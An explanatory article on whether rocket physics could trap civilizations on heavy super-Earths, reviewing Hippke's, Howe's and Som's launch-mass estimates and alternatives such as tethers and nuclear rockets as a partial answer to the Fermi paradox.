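# The super-Earth gravity trap as a partial answer to the Fermi paradox

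## Why might a heavy planet keep its inhabitants at home?

The super-Earth gravity trap is the idea that a civilization on a rocky planet much heavier than Earth may never reach space, because the rocket it would need is impractically large. The idea rests on a calculation that Michael Hippke, an independent researcher affiliated with the Sonneberg Observatory in Germany, published in *Spaceflight from Super-Earths is difficult* (2018). If many inhabited planets are this heavy, their civilizations may have stayed at home, which would partly explain why nobody on Earth has seen a sign of them. The label "gravity trap" does not come from Hippke's paper.

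### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where intelligent life could have arisen and the absence of any sign of it. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) argues that life ought to be common, because planets are common, physics and chemistry work the same way everywhere, and life appeared early in Earth's history. A technological species took about four billion years to evolve here, which might mean that such species are rare even where life is not. But the average rocky planet in the Galaxy is about seven billion years old. If evolution elsewhere keeps roughly Earth's pace, other technological species should exist, with an average head start of some 2.5 billion years. Crawford sees human existence as central to the paradox, because humans would not be here if any of these species had taken over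 Earth for their own purposes.

The Fermi paradox gets its name from a 1950 lunch at Los Alamos, where the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" Drawing on the recollections of the others at the table, *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) concludes that Fermi doubted the feasibility of interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. Michael Hart made the stronger argument in 1975 that aliens would by now have colonized the Galaxy, so their absence from Earth proves there are none. He sorted the alternative explanations into four groups and rejected them all. The gravity trap belongs to the group he called "physical explanations", which covers anything that makes the journey infeasible. It is therefore closer to Fermi's doubt than to Hart's conclusion, although the obstacle lies in the first few hundred kilometers of the trip rather than the light-years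 that follow. Gray wants to retire the phrase "Fermi paradox". A reply, *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), argues that the problem remains central to SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, whatever it is called.

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson lists nine steps from dead matter to visible expansion into space: the right star system, reproducing molecules, simple and then complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present state, and a "colonization explosion." Nothing among the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have completed all nine, so at least one step must be far less likely than it looks. Hanson calls this barrier, whether one step or several, the Great Filter. By his rough accounting, eleven hard steps could make up a filter of the necessary size if, on average, each let through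 no more than about one candidate in a hundred.

If the hard part is in the past, say at the origin of life, humanity was lucky enough to get past it. If it lies ahead, something stops nearly every civilization that gets as far as ours, and we have no special reason to expect to be an exception. Hanson therefore regards the discovery of aliens as probably bad news, because the easier it was to reach our stage, the more of the filter remains ahead of us.

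A gravity trap would stop a civilization between the eighth and ninth steps of Hanson's list, but its cause belongs to the first step, since a planet gets its mass when it forms. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), which restates the list, counts a suitable planet as part of that first step. Hanson calls such a step "discrete", meaning that there is only one chance to pass it and failure is permanent. Humanity has passed this one, because rockets do leave Earth. Whatever share of the filter the gravity trap can account for is therefore behind us, which is mildly reassuring. Hanson also considers the possibility that fast travel between the stars is much harder for everyone than it looks. In that case, humanity would have good chances of survival but little prospect of going anywhere quickly.

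### Why anyone would expect life on a super-Earth

A super-Earth here means a rocky planet heavier than Earth, up to about ten Earth masses. Astronomers often use the term for any planet in that mass range. *Better Than Earth* (Heller, 2015) describes such planets as extremely common around other stars, though the Sun has none. Many of the heavier ones probably have deep gas envelopes and resemble a small Neptune more than a large Earth. Planets up to perhaps twice Earth's diameter are more likely to be made of iron and rock. In a May 2018 commentary, the SETI Institute said that planets 1.2 to 2 times Earth's diameter were 50 percent more common than Earth-sized ones among the exoplanets found by then.

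However common these planets are, they are relevant to the Fermi paradox only if something lives on them, and there is a case that they suit life better than Earth does. Heller and Armstrong (2014), in *Superhabitable Worlds*, introduced the word "superhabitable" for planets with gentler conditions than ours, and concluded that these will tend to be somewhat heavier than Earth. Much of their reasoning is that a bigger planet stays hot inside for longer. This heat drives plate tectonics and volcanoes, which return to the air the carbon dioxide that weathering has locked into rock. Without that cycle, the greenhouse effect weakens and the planet may freeze over. A hot, churning iron core also maintains a magnetic field, which shields the surface from radiation.

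Stronger gravity also helps life by holding a thicker atmosphere, which adds protection, and by flattening the landscape, so that water collects in shallow seas dotted with islands instead of a few deep basins. Shallow water on Earth has more biodiversity than the deep ocean, and Heller adds that evolution might be faster on isolated islands. A planet of twice Earth's mass would be about 25 percent wider and have 56 percent more surface to live on.

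None of this rests on an observation of life elsewhere, and Heller and Armstrong make the case only for planets up to two or three Earth masses. Beyond about three to five, Heller warns, the mantle may become too stiff under pressure to let heat out, and plate tectonics may cease. *A more comprehensive habitable zone for finding life on other planets* (2018) cites simulations in which plate tectonics becomes difficult on planets only slightly heavier than Earth. A much heavier planet might also keep its original hydrogen atmosphere, which could hinder the start of life. These limits complicate the gravity trap argument, because escape is hardest from the heaviest super-Earths, where the biological case is weakest. Hippke's main example is a planet of nearly ten Earth masses.

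### Escape velocity

A stone thrown upward slows down and falls back. Throw it fast enough and it never does, because gravity weakens with height and cannot use up all of its speed. The lowest speed at which this happens is the escape velocity, and it follows from a comparison of two energies. A body of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv². To carry it from the surface of a planet of mass M and radius R to an unlimited distance costs GMm/R, where G is the gravitational constant. Set the two equal, and the mass of the body cancels:

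v = √(2GM/R)

Earth's escape velocity is 11.2 km/s. Orbital velocity, the speed at which a craft circles just above the surface, is smaller by a factor of √2, or about 7.9 km/s for Earth. Both figures ignore air resistance. Reaching escape velocity frees a craft from its planet but not from its star. Williams (2018) notes in *The challenges of an alien spaceflight program* that escaping the Sun from Earth's distance takes about 42 km/s. Earth's own motion provides some 30 km/s of that. The gravity trap concerns escape from the planet.

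A heavy planet can be hard to leave even if its surface gravity is modest, because escape velocity also depends on radius. Surface gravity is g = GM/R², so the formula above is the same as v = √(2gR). If two planets have equal surface gravity, the wider one is harder to leave because its pull weakens more slowly with height. Saturn is an extreme case in our solar system. Gravity at its cloud tops is only slightly stronger than on Earth, but its escape velocity is about 35 km/s because it is more than nine times as wide.

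Among rocky planets the gap between surface gravity and escape velocity, both relative to Earth's, is smaller, and gravity increases more. Heller's planet of two Earth masses would have an escape velocity of about 14.2 km/s, or 1.26 times Earth's, and a surface gravity 1.28 times Earth's. For Kepler-20b, the heavy planet in Hippke's example, *Stuck in the Well* (Koberlein, 2018) gives 2.8 times Earth's surface gravity and about 2.3 times its escape velocity.

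### The rocket equation

A rocket gains speed by throwing part of its own mass backward. Each kilogram of exhaust carries momentum away, and what is left of the rocket gains the same amount in the other direction. Summed over the whole burn, this gives

delta-v = exhaust velocity × ln(mass ratio)

Here delta-v is the total change in speed the rocket can give itself, ln is the natural logarithm, and the mass ratio is the mass at launch divided by the mass once the fuel is gone. The equation is usually named after Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published it in 1903, but it was first derived in weapons research in the early 1800s, according to lecture notes from the University of Maryland. Engineers rate an engine by its specific impulse, which is measured in seconds and gives the exhaust velocity when multiplied by 9.81 m/s².

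Because of the logarithm in the rocket equation, launch mass grows exponentially with target speed. Fuel for the last part of the flight is dead weight during the first part, so the rocket needs more fuel to lift that fuel, and still more to lift the addition. Every time the target speed rises by one exhaust velocity, the launch mass grows by a factor of 2.72.

The first version of Hippke's paper, *Super-Earths in Need for Extremly Big Rockets* (2018), calculates the mass ratio a rocket needs to escape Earth with a specific impulse of 350 seconds, or an exhaust velocity of 3.43 km/s. For one ton to remain when the fuel runs out, a rocket needs a launch mass of 2.7 tons to gain 3.43 km/s, 7.4 tons to gain twice that speed, and 20 tons to gain three times that speed. Earth's escape velocity is 3.26 times the exhaust velocity, which gives a mass ratio of about 26, so 25 of every 26 tons on the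 launch pad are propellant.

That figure depends heavily on the engine. At 450 seconds, the top of the range that Hippke gives for hydrogen and oxygen, the ratio drops to just under 13. The ratio is also a minimum, because the remaining ton includes tanks and engines as well as cargo, and the calculation ignores air resistance and the thrust spent holding the rocket up while it climbs. For real rockets, the launch-to-payload ratio is more informative because it counts only the useful load at the end. Hippke puts it at 68 for the Saturn V on its way to the Moon and 83 for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

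The example also shows why the difference between surface gravity and escape velocity matters. In the abstract of *Spaceflight from Super-Earths is difficult*, Hippke describes the fuel mass as an exponential function of surface gravity, but this is shorthand. The exponent is the escape velocity divided by the exhaust velocity. Kepler-20b has 2.8 times Earth's surface gravity and 2.3 times its escape velocity, and scaling the exponent by 2.8 instead of 2.3 would inflate the mass ratio about fivefold.

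In 2012, before Hippke, the NASA astronaut Don Pettit used the rocket equation to estimate the largest planet that a hydrogen-oxygen rocket could leave, assuming that no rocket can be more than 96 percent propellant. *If Earth Were 50 Percent Larger, We Might Be Stuck Here*, by Pomeroy, gives his answer as a radius of 9,680 km, about half as large again as Earth's. The answer depends on the planet's density. A rocket of 96 percent propellant has a mass ratio of 25, which at a specific impulse of 450 seconds yields 14.2 km/s. A planet of Earth's density reaches that escape velocity when it is only 27 percent wider than Earth, so Pettit's figure requires a planet that gets less dense as it gets wider. Heller's comfortable planet of two Earth masses also has an escape velocity of 14.2 km/s. But this limit applies to a single-stage rocket. Real launchers drop empty tanks and engines on the way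 up, and with enough stages they could exceed it, though the size of the rocket needed would rise steeply.

### From joke to journal article

Hippke's version began as a joke, though it uses the ordinary equations. In the March 2018 preprint, he describes it as "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject", a line he says was inspired by the economist Paul Krugman. He calls the aliens "SEALs", short for Super-Earthlings. He suggests that those without a high mountain to launch from use shovels to build one that rises above the atmosphere, and that those on ocean planets could launch from a giant floating turtle.

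A sober two-page version followed in April, and Choi reported in *No Way Out?* that Hippke had submitted it to the *International Journal of Astrobiology*. The new version kept the main fuel figures but dropped the turtles and a remark in the abstract that a single launch from a world much heavier than ten Earth masses would require burning most of the planet. Hippke instead suggests nuclear propulsion for such worlds. The journal put the article online on 2 August 2018, with an added section on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) and a new last sentence in the abstract saying that the result is relevant to space colonization and SETI.

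Neither the April preprint nor the journal article mentions the Fermi paradox. Hippke told Choi that civilizations on super-Earths would be "to some extent arrested on their home planet" and might turn to lasers or radio telescopes for interstellar communication. That claim about their behavior leaves open whether anyone could detect them. Journalists made the link to the paradox. CORDIS's *What if aliens can't reach Earth because they're trapped on their worlds?*, a news item from the European Union's research information service, offered basic physics as a possible reason for the missing evidence of aliens. Astronomy's *Spaceflight from exoplanets is more difficult than you might think* (2018) explicitly called the difficulty of spaceflight a potential answer to the Fermi paradox, but it also misreported one of Hippke's fuel figures for the super-Earth as the requirement on Earth. Anders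 Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who liked the paper, had already told Gizmodo in April that the idea was unlikely to be a good explanation for why no aliens have visited.

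## How large a rocket does it take to leave a super-Earth?

Hippke's example planet has ten times Earth's mass and 1.7 times its radius, which gives it an escape velocity of 27.1 km/s. A single-stage rocket with a specific impulse of 350 seconds needs a mass ratio of 26 to escape Earth. To escape this planet, it would have to gain 7.9 times its exhaust velocity, which requires a mass ratio of e^7.9, or about 2,700. Each ton that escapes therefore takes 104 times as much fuel as it would from Earth.

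Nobody could build such a rocket, because the tanks, engines and cargo together would have to make up only 1/2,700 of the launch mass. Hippke gets a more realistic figure by multiplying the Falcon Heavy's launch-to-payload mass ratio of 83 by 104. One ton of payload would then need roughly 9,000 tons of fuel, about three times the mass of a Saturn V. The 6.2-ton James Webb Space Telescope would need 55,000 tons, and a 45-ton Apollo mission to the Moon would need 400,000 tons.

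This multiplication combines a ratio between the mass ratios of ideal rockets (104) with a figure for a real rocket with stages (83). It assumes that tanks and engines make up the same share of the final mass on both planets. But a faster rocket needs more stages, and each one adds tanks and engines that the stages below must lift, so the true factor should be higher than 104 for the same engines.

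In *Spaceflight from Super-Earths is difficult*, Hippke likens the 400,000-ton rocket to the Great Pyramid and says it is probably "a realistic limit for chemical rockets regarding cost constraints." The pyramid weighs about 6 million tons, fifteen times as much. More importantly, the limit is a guess about what a civilization would pay for, not a physical threshold. It also assumes an Apollo-sized payload. By the same arithmetic, a 400,000-ton rocket carrying one ton could leave a planet with an escape velocity of about 40 km/s.

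Hippke concludes that chemical launches remain plausible up to about ten Earth masses and become unrealistic beyond that. His example planet also has ten Earth masses, close to the mass of the heaviest rocky planet he could cite. The fuel requirement rises smoothly through that mass.

### Checking the example

The example is a rounded version of Kepler-20 b, for which *A 1.9 Earth radius rocky planet* (2016) gives 9.7 Earth masses and 1.87 Earth radii. The difference in radius matters more than the difference in mass. With the measured values, escape velocity drops to about 25.5 km/s and the mass ratio to about 1,700, which is 64 times Earth's instead of 104. The mass is uncertain by about 1.4 Earth masses in either direction, which alone gives a mass ratio anywhere from about 950 to 2,800. Hippke's example is near the top of this range. Kepler-20 b orbits its star every 3.7 days and must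 be far too hot for life as we know it, so it shows only that rocky planets can get this heavy.

The preprint of *Spaceflight from Super-Earths is difficult* includes a short formula for the fuel per ton of payload, 3.3 exp(g0), that does not reproduce the paper's own results. Here g0 has to mean the planet's surface gravity in units of Earth's. The formula gives 9 for Earth, where the calculation gave 26, and 105 for the example planet, with its 3.46 g, where the calculation gave 2,700. The journal abstract has plain exp(g0), which gives even lower values. Hippke's starting formula, exp(escape velocity / exhaust velocity), reproduces the results.

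The 3.3 was probably meant to be in the exponent, since Earth's escape velocity is about 3.3 times the exhaust velocity. In the joke version of the paper, Hippke calculates that a rocket burning all the ordinary matter in the universe, 10^50 kg, could overcome a surface gravity of 35.3 g. This roughly matches exp(3.3 g0) for a one-kilogram payload. But the corrected law holds only for planets of Earth's density, where surface gravity and escape velocity both grow in proportion to the radius. The example planet is twice as dense as Earth, and exp(3.3 g0) would give it a mass ratio of about 90,000.

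According to the preprint's conclusion, each launch from a world with 10 g or more would use up "a sizable fraction of the planet." This greatly overstates the fuel needed at 10 g. A planet with that surface gravity and Earth's density would be ten times as wide as Earth and a thousand times as massive, or about 6 × 10^24 tons. Its escape velocity would be 112 km/s, for which the rocket equation gives about 10^14 tons of fuel per ton of payload. No one could launch that much, but it is only about one part in 40 billion of the planet's mass. At Earth's density, the fuel for one ton of payload would not match the planet's mass until around 18 g.

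### How much the fuel matters

Hippke's 350 seconds is the low end of his range for hydrogen and oxygen, and a better engine lowers the required mass ratio more on a heavy planet than on Earth. Howe (2018), in *A Tether-Assisted Space Launch System for Super-Earths*, calculates the mass ratio for the same planet with better engines. The Earth column below uses the same formula with Earth's escape velocity of 11.2 km/s.

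| Propellant | Specific impulse | Mass ratio, example planet | Mass ratio, Earth | Example planet relative to Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen, low end | 350 s | 2,700 | 26 | 104 times |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, middle | 400 s | 1,006 | 17 | 58 times |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, high end | 450 s | 466 | 13 | 37 times |
| Lithium, fluorine and hydrogen | 542 s | 164 | 8 | 20 times |

The often repeated factor of 104 assumes a mediocre engine. With the best hydrogen engines, a rocket leaving the heavy planet needs 37 times the mass ratio of one leaving Earth. The lithium and fluorine mixture is the most powerful chemical fuel anyone has tested, but Howe expects the difficulty of handling and supplying it to cancel most of the savings.

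Howe is more pessimistic than Hippke about the same planet. He thinks the cost would most likely be prohibitive and doubts that chemical rockets alone could support a space program there. They agree on the physics but differ on what a society would pay. Howe supports his view by comparing the mass ratios with the Saturn V's figure of 68, but that figure is the ratio of launch mass to payload. The super-Earth's ratio of 466 should be compared with 13 instead, so the gap between that planet and Earth is wider than his comparison suggests.

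### A rocket with stages

Hippke and Howe both assume a single-stage rocket and ignore the losses of a real ascent. Som (2026), in *Multistage Rocket Optimization, Geophysics, and the Spacefaring Envelope of Habitable Super-Earths*, adds much of what they leave out. Som's rocket must put a one-ton payload, about the mass of a Voyager probe, on an escape trajectory. A standard mass-radius relation for planets of Earth-like composition gives a planet of ten Earth masses a radius 1.86 times Earth's, close to that measured for Kepler-20 b, and an escape velocity of 25.9 km/s.

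Som adds two losses to this speed. The first comes from the thrust the rocket spends holding itself up while it climbs, which adds 1.5 km/s on Earth and about 2.5 km/s at ten Earth masses. The second is air resistance, which the model calculates by following a vertical ascent through the atmosphere. Tanks, engines and other structure make up a tenth of each stage's mass. The top two stages burn hydrogen with a specific impulse of 450 seconds, and any stages below them burn kerosene at 350 seconds. Under these assumptions, even a hydrogen rocket can gain at most 10.2 km/s in one stage, so escape from Earth already requires more than one.

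Enough stages can reach any speed, so the model needs a reason to stop adding them. Som gives each stage a 97 percent chance of working and looks for the design with the lowest expected launch mass per successful mission. In effect, another stage is worthwhile only if it makes the rocket more than 3 percent lighter. These are the best designs at Earth's air pressure:

| Planet mass (Earth = 1) | Escape velocity (km/s) | Stages | First-stage engines | Mission reliability | Launch mass (tons) |
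|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 44 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 170 |
| 4 | 18.6 | 6 | 3 | 0.83 | 809 |
| 6 | 21.5 | 8 | 9 | 0.78 | 2,363 |
| 10 | 25.9 | 11 | 55 | 0.72 | 11,487 |
| 11.5 | 27.3 | 11 | 98 | 0.72 | 19,140 |

Sending a one-ton probe off a planet of slightly more than six Earth masses takes a rocket as heavy as the Saturn V. At ten Earth masses, the rocket must be about four times as heavy, and more than a quarter of launches fail. Even a thick atmosphere adds little to the launch mass on a super-Earth. Raising the surface pressure from a tenth of Earth's to ten times Earth's adds only about 3 percent at four Earth masses, compared with about 35 percent at half an Earth mass.

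Som also checks whether each planet could have plate tectonics and a magnetic field, and all of them pass. Mars also passes, though it has neither today, so Som treats these checks as preliminary. The checks do not address Heller's concern that a heavy planet's mantle may be too stiff, because they assume the same viscosity for every planet.

Som tests the model against real rockets, an advantage over the earlier estimates. The ratios of launch mass to payload for six vehicles, from the small Electron to the Saturn V, rise with speed about as the model predicts, but all are higher than predicted. The predicted launch mass is 73 percent of the real one for the Saturn V, the closest match, but only about half for the Falcon Heavy, NASA's Space Launch System and the Atlas V. Real rockets have heavier structures and less efficient engines than the model assumes, so its figures for super-Earths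 are also lower bounds. At ten Earth masses, a rocket built to the standard of those last three rockets would weigh at least 23,000 tons, and probably more, because excess weight compounds with each added stage.

The choice of fuel, by contrast, may make the estimated rocket larger than necessary. The two-stage rocket for Earth burns only hydrogen, whereas nine of the eleven stages at ten Earth masses burn kerosene, and the model makes every stage supply an equal share of the speed. With hydrogen in all eleven stages, the same equations give about 1,800 tons instead of 11,487. That figure is too low, because liquid hydrogen is bulky and needs large, heavy tanks. Still, a civilization that badly wanted to leave would have good reason to use more hydrogen than Som assumes.

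### Where does the ceiling come from?

Som puts the practical ceiling for chemical escape at about 11.5 Earth masses and writes that this "independently corroborates" Hippke's ceiling of about ten. Som's figure assumes that the first stage can have no more than 100 engines the size of the F-1, five of which lifted the Saturn V. That limit is generous, since the largest clusters flown have 27 to 33 engines, but it is still a choice, as is Hippke's figure of 400,000 tons.

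Launch mass climbs so steeply with planetary mass that even a large change in the rule moves either ceiling only a little, which counts in favor of both. Allowing 50 or 200 engines instead of 100 shifts the ceiling by two or three Earth masses. If the rocket weighs twice what the model predicts, as most real ones do, it needs twice the engines, and the ceiling falls to just under ten Earth masses.

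The difference in payload is a bigger problem, because Hippke's cost limit is based on 45 tons and Som's engine limit on one ton. For 45 tons at ten Earth masses, Som's equations give a launch mass of 517,000 tons and roughly 2,500 engines, which exceeds both limits. With 100 engines, a rocket could launch that payload from a planet of at most just under four Earth masses. It could launch a 100-kilogram probe from a planet of nearly 20 Earth masses, which is heavier than any super-Earth as defined here. The two limits, 10 and 11.5 Earth masses, are therefore close partly by coincidence, since they rest on different conventions and payloads.

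Without the engine rule and the reliability penalty, Som's ceiling for launching one ton rises to about 25.7 Earth masses. A rocket with unlimited stages can reach any speed, so this ceiling must also depend on some cutoff. It is close to the planet mass at which the launch mass reaches Hippke's 400,000 tons.

The launch masses are better evidence of agreement than the ceilings. To send one ton of payload away from a planet of ten Earth masses, Hippke calculates a launch mass of 9,000 tons and Som about 11,500. For an Apollo payload, they calculate 400,000 and 517,000 tons. But some errors cancel here too. Hippke starts from a real rocket on Earth, with a launch mass of 83 tons per ton of payload, and multiplies by 104. Som starts from an idealized rocket that needs only 44 tons on Earth, and ends up with 261 times as much. Both calculations also use the same rocket equation, so they could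 hardly differ on the exponential growth. Som's contribution is to show that this growth persists when staging and losses are included and the results are compared with flown hardware.

### Short and fat

A rocket of this size would be much wider for its height than a Saturn V. Hebbeker (2020), in *Shape of Big Rockets*, points out that a rocket must first lift its own weight off the pad. Its thrust depends on how much exhaust it can push out, and so on the area of its base. Its weight depends on its volume, which is the base area times the height, so doubling the height doubles the weight without adding thrust. Rockets with a given fuel and engine design therefore have a maximum height, and a heavier one can only get wider.

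Using the Saturn V's first stage as a model, with a radius of 5 meters and a height of 40, Hebbeker finds that a 400,000-ton rocket under Earth's gravity would have the same height but a radius of 70 meters. At the 3.46 g of Hippke's planet, the maximum height shrinks by a factor of 3.46, and the rocket becomes a disk about 12 meters tall and 260 meters across. Science Illustrated's *A one-way ticket to Keplar-20b* instead gives the 400,000-ton rocket a height of 569 meters, the result of enlarging a Saturn V without changing its proportions. A rocket that tall could not lift off with engines like the Saturn V's.

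### Would a slightly larger Earth have trapped us?

A popular claim puts the limit much lower, at a planet only 50 percent larger than Earth. The claim comes from Don Pettit's 2012 estimate, which applies only to a single-stage rocket. The estimate is very generous for a single stage, because it assumes that propellant makes up 96 percent of the rocket's mass. Pettit took that figure from the Space Shuttle's external tank, which had no engines of its own.

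The claim has also changed in retelling. Live Science's *What If Earth Was 50% Bigger?* repeats the text of *If Earth Were 50 Percent Larger, We Might Be Stuck Here* but inserts "while maintaining the same density" in brackets. That condition is inconsistent with Pettit's numbers. At Earth's density, a planet of his radius has an escape velocity of 17 km/s, and a rocket would need a mass ratio of about 47 to reach it, not the 25 he assumed.

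Jatan.space's *The giant leap for humanity was not stepping on the Moon* describes Pettit's planet as 50 percent more massive than Earth, rather than 50 percent wider, and concludes that even hydrogen and oxygen could not get anyone to space. This is wrong even on Pettit's assumptions. A rocky planet of 1.5 Earth masses has an escape velocity of about 13 km/s, which a hydrogen rocket can reach with a mass ratio of only 19. By Som's figures, a rocket weighing 170 tons at launch could send a one-ton probe away from a planet of twice Earth's mass. Even if a real rocket weighed twice as much, it would be much lighter than a Falcon Heavy.

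Matteo Ceriotti, a space systems engineer at the University of Glasgow, gave a more careful answer in The Naked Scientists' *Would a heavier Earth keep us from space?* (2021). He said "it depends," since a heavier Earth would make it harder to launch a given mass but might not make it impossible. Crewed missions have less margin than probes. *A new Biocomplexity article*, a forum discussion, quotes Guillermo Gonzalez, whose work Som builds on, as writing that Earth is "near the upper limit in mass for manned space travel." That limit looks too strict. Under Som's 100-engine rule, a rocket could launch an Apollo mission from a planet of nearly four Earth masses, or about three if the rocket weighs twice what the model predicts.

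## Could they leave without relying on chemical rockets alone?

The rockets considered so far burn chemical fuel all the way from the ground to escape velocity. A civilization on a heavy planet could also start from a better site, stop in orbit on the way, or use another source of energy. This section again uses Hippke's example planet, which has a surface gravity of 3.46 g and an escape velocity of 27.1 km/s.

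### Mountains and oceans

A rocket engine works better in thin air, because outside pressure reduces its thrust. In *Spaceflight from Super-Earths is difficult*, Hippke puts the difference between sea level and vacuum at about 25 percent for the Space Shuttle's main engine. But a rocket leaves the thick air quickly. If it gains its first 2 km/s at the lower performance and the rest at the higher, it needs only 10 to 15 percent more mass at launch than if it had the higher performance throughout. Som found that air resistance matters even less on such a heavy planet. The height itself barely helps, since starting 10 km up lowers the escape velocity by about 12 m/s.

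Hippke also expects heavy planets to have low mountains, because tall ones collapse under their own weight. But stronger gravity squeezes the atmosphere into a shallower layer. With air like Earth's, a 2.6 km peak on the example planet would stand above as much of the atmosphere as Mount Everest does here. Launching from a mountain there would therefore help about as little as it does on Earth.

Inhabitants of a planet covered by ocean would also have no solid ground to launch from. Hippke suggests using floating platforms or launching rockets the way submarines launch missiles, with an explosive charge that turns water to steam, which pushes the missile up a tube. Submarine missiles weigh less than 100 tons, so a platform seems more realistic for a rocket weighing thousands of tons. Neither method reduces the fuel needed, and Hippke doesn't explain how anyone would make fuel and build rockets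 on such a world.

### Orbit first

A spacecraft can enter orbit first and accelerate to escape velocity later. Orbital velocity at the example planet is 19.2 km/s, and Howe calculates that reaching it with a specific impulse of 400 seconds requires a mass ratio of 134. He calls this harder than a launch from Earth but "readily achievable with current technology."

Som's equations support him when stages and ascent losses are included. A rocket that puts one ton into low orbit around this planet would weigh about 1,300 tons, while one that sends the same ton out of the planet's gravity would weigh 19,000 tons. Even if a real orbital rocket weighed twice as much as calculated, it would be lighter than a Saturn V. Koberlein is much more pessimistic, writing that a rocket like the Falcon Heavy could put only 40 kg into orbit around Kepler-20b. That may be fair for a rocket designed for Earth,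 but one of the same mass with enough stages should put roughly a ton into orbit.

A craft in orbit no longer needs strong thrust to keep from falling, so it can switch to an ion engine, which uses electricity to accelerate charged atoms to very high speed. Howe describes the fuel needed as negligible next to a chemical rocket's, which understates it a little. To escape by spiraling outward under weak thrust, a craft has to gain about as much speed as it already has in orbit, here 19.2 km/s. At a specific impulse of 3,000 seconds, that takes a mass ratio of 1.9, so almost half the craft is propellant. A chemical engine could leave orbit with a short burn of 7.9 km/s, but at a mass ratio of 7.6. The ion engine would take more than five years to escape if it gained 10 m/s a day. It cannot replace the launch rocket, because its thrust is far too weak to lift anything off the ground.

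A civilization could also assemble a heavy ship in orbit from many small launches. Hippke's figure of 400,000 tons for an Apollo mission assumes a single rocket. With a chemical engine from orbit onward, the same 45-ton payload would need about 340 tons in orbit, or 340 launches of 1,300 tons each. The total is about 440,000 tons, so assembly in orbit saves no fuel, but no single rocket has to be bigger than those humans have already flown. With ion engines, the total falls to about 110,000 tons, not counting the engines and their power supply.

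### A rotating tether

Howe's own proposal is a long cable that orbits the planet while spinning end over end. At the bottom of each turn, the lower end moves backward relative to the cable's center, so it passes over the planet more slowly than the center does. A rocket that has not reached orbital velocity can catch the lower end there, ride the cable for half a turn, and let go at the top, where the spin adds to the orbital motion.

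The cable adds twice its tip speed to the craft's speed. An untapered spinning cable breaks at a tip speed of √(2 × strength / density). For a full-sized cable of carbon nanotubes, Howe uses an estimated strength of 22 gigapascals (GPa) and a density of 1.5 g/cm³, which gives 5.4 km/s. The rocket then has to reach 13.8 km/s to meet the lower end. The craft leaves the upper end at 24.6 km/s and needs another 2.5 km/s to escape. Rockets therefore supply 16.3 km/s instead of 27.1 km/s.

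The following figures compare the routes. The mass ratios are for an ideal single-stage rocket with a specific impulse of 400 seconds. The launch masses come from applying Som's equations to each trip with a one-ton payload.

| Trip | Speed from rockets (km/s) | Mass ratio | Launch mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from Earth | 11.2 | 17 | 44 |
| Direct escape from the example planet | 27.1 | 1,006 | 19,000 |
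| Low orbit around the example planet | 19.2 | 134 | 1,300 |
| Escape from the example planet with a tether | 16.3 | 64 | 480 |

Howe considers the tether launch comparable to launches from Earth because 64 is close to the Saturn V's 68, but this again compares an ideal rocket with a real one. The launch would need about eleven times as much rocket as an escape from Earth, still a great improvement on a factor of more than 400.

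The planet's inhabitants would need to reach orbit before they could build a tether, but Howe thinks one conventional launch carrying a thin "seed" tether would be enough. Robotic climbers would then ride up on suborbital rockets, dock with the tether and add strands until it could carry heavy loads.

Even with the system in place, the rocket would have only a few seconds to dock. Howe's 5.4 km/s is the speed at which an untapered cable would break under its own spin, so the cable must be thicker toward the middle to carry a load safely. With a safety factor of two, it would weigh about 35 times as much as its load. Each launch would also take momentum from the tether. A tether of that mass would lose about 0.3 km/s per launch, enough to drop it from a low orbit into the atmosphere, so it would have to be much heavier or orbit higher. Howe suggests restoring the momentum with ion engines,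 by catching incoming cargo, or by pushing against the planet's magnetic field.

Nobody has used such a tether to launch anything from Earth. Howe calculates that existing fibers such as Kevlar would be strong enough for a tether that would leave a rocket needing to supply only 5.2 km/s to escape Earth.

### Nuclear rockets

A nuclear thermal rocket pumps hydrogen through a hot reactor and lets it expand through a nozzle. Hydrogen molecules are so light that they leave much faster than the steam from a chemical engine. The United States tested such engines on the ground in the 1960s and early 1970s in its NERVA program. Orrerie's *Nuclear Thermal and Electric Propulsion* gives their specific impulse as 800 to 900 seconds. At 900 seconds, a rocket needs a mass ratio of about 22 to escape the example planet. That is comparable to a chemical rocket escaping Earth, which needs a ratio of 26 at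 350 seconds or 17 at 400 seconds.

By this measure the gravity trap disappears, but the rocket equation does not include thrust. A complete NERVA test engine fired in 1969 produced about 245 kilonewtons (kN) and weighed about 18 tons. At 3.46 g its weight would be about 620 kN, so it could not have lifted itself, let alone a tank of hydrogen. A flight version would have been lighter than this test model.

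A more powerful reactor would not solve the problem. Orrerie gives a peak thrust of about 930 kN for Phoebus-2A, the most powerful nuclear rocket reactor ever run. On the example planet, this could hold up 27 tons. At a mass ratio of 22, no more than about 1.2 tons could be left when the hydrogen ran out, including the reactor, the tank and the cargo. Adding reactors would not help, since each adds its own weight. A single-stage rocket would need engines with a thrust of more than 76 times their weight on Earth. The best chemical engines exceed this, but no nuclear engine has come close.

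A nuclear thermal engine is therefore a poor first stage but a good last one. From low orbit, it could complete the escape with a mass ratio of 2.5, compared with 7.6 for a chemical engine, and much faster than an ion engine could. DARPA's *Demonstration Rocket for Agile Cislunar Operations* puts the thrust-to-weight ratio of nuclear thermal engines at around 10,000 times that of electric ones. Koberlein likewise expects nuclear rockets to carry craft between planets rather than up from the ground.

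As of 2026, demonstrations of nuclear propulsion are still only planned. DARPA ended its nuclear propulsion project, DRACO, after five years because the costs no longer matched the benefits, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA's DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more* (2025). The Space Review quotes the agency's deputy director as saying that cheaper chemical launches had made a nuclear engine's efficiency less valuable. On a super-Earth, where chemical launches cost far more, the same calculation might favor the nuclear engine.

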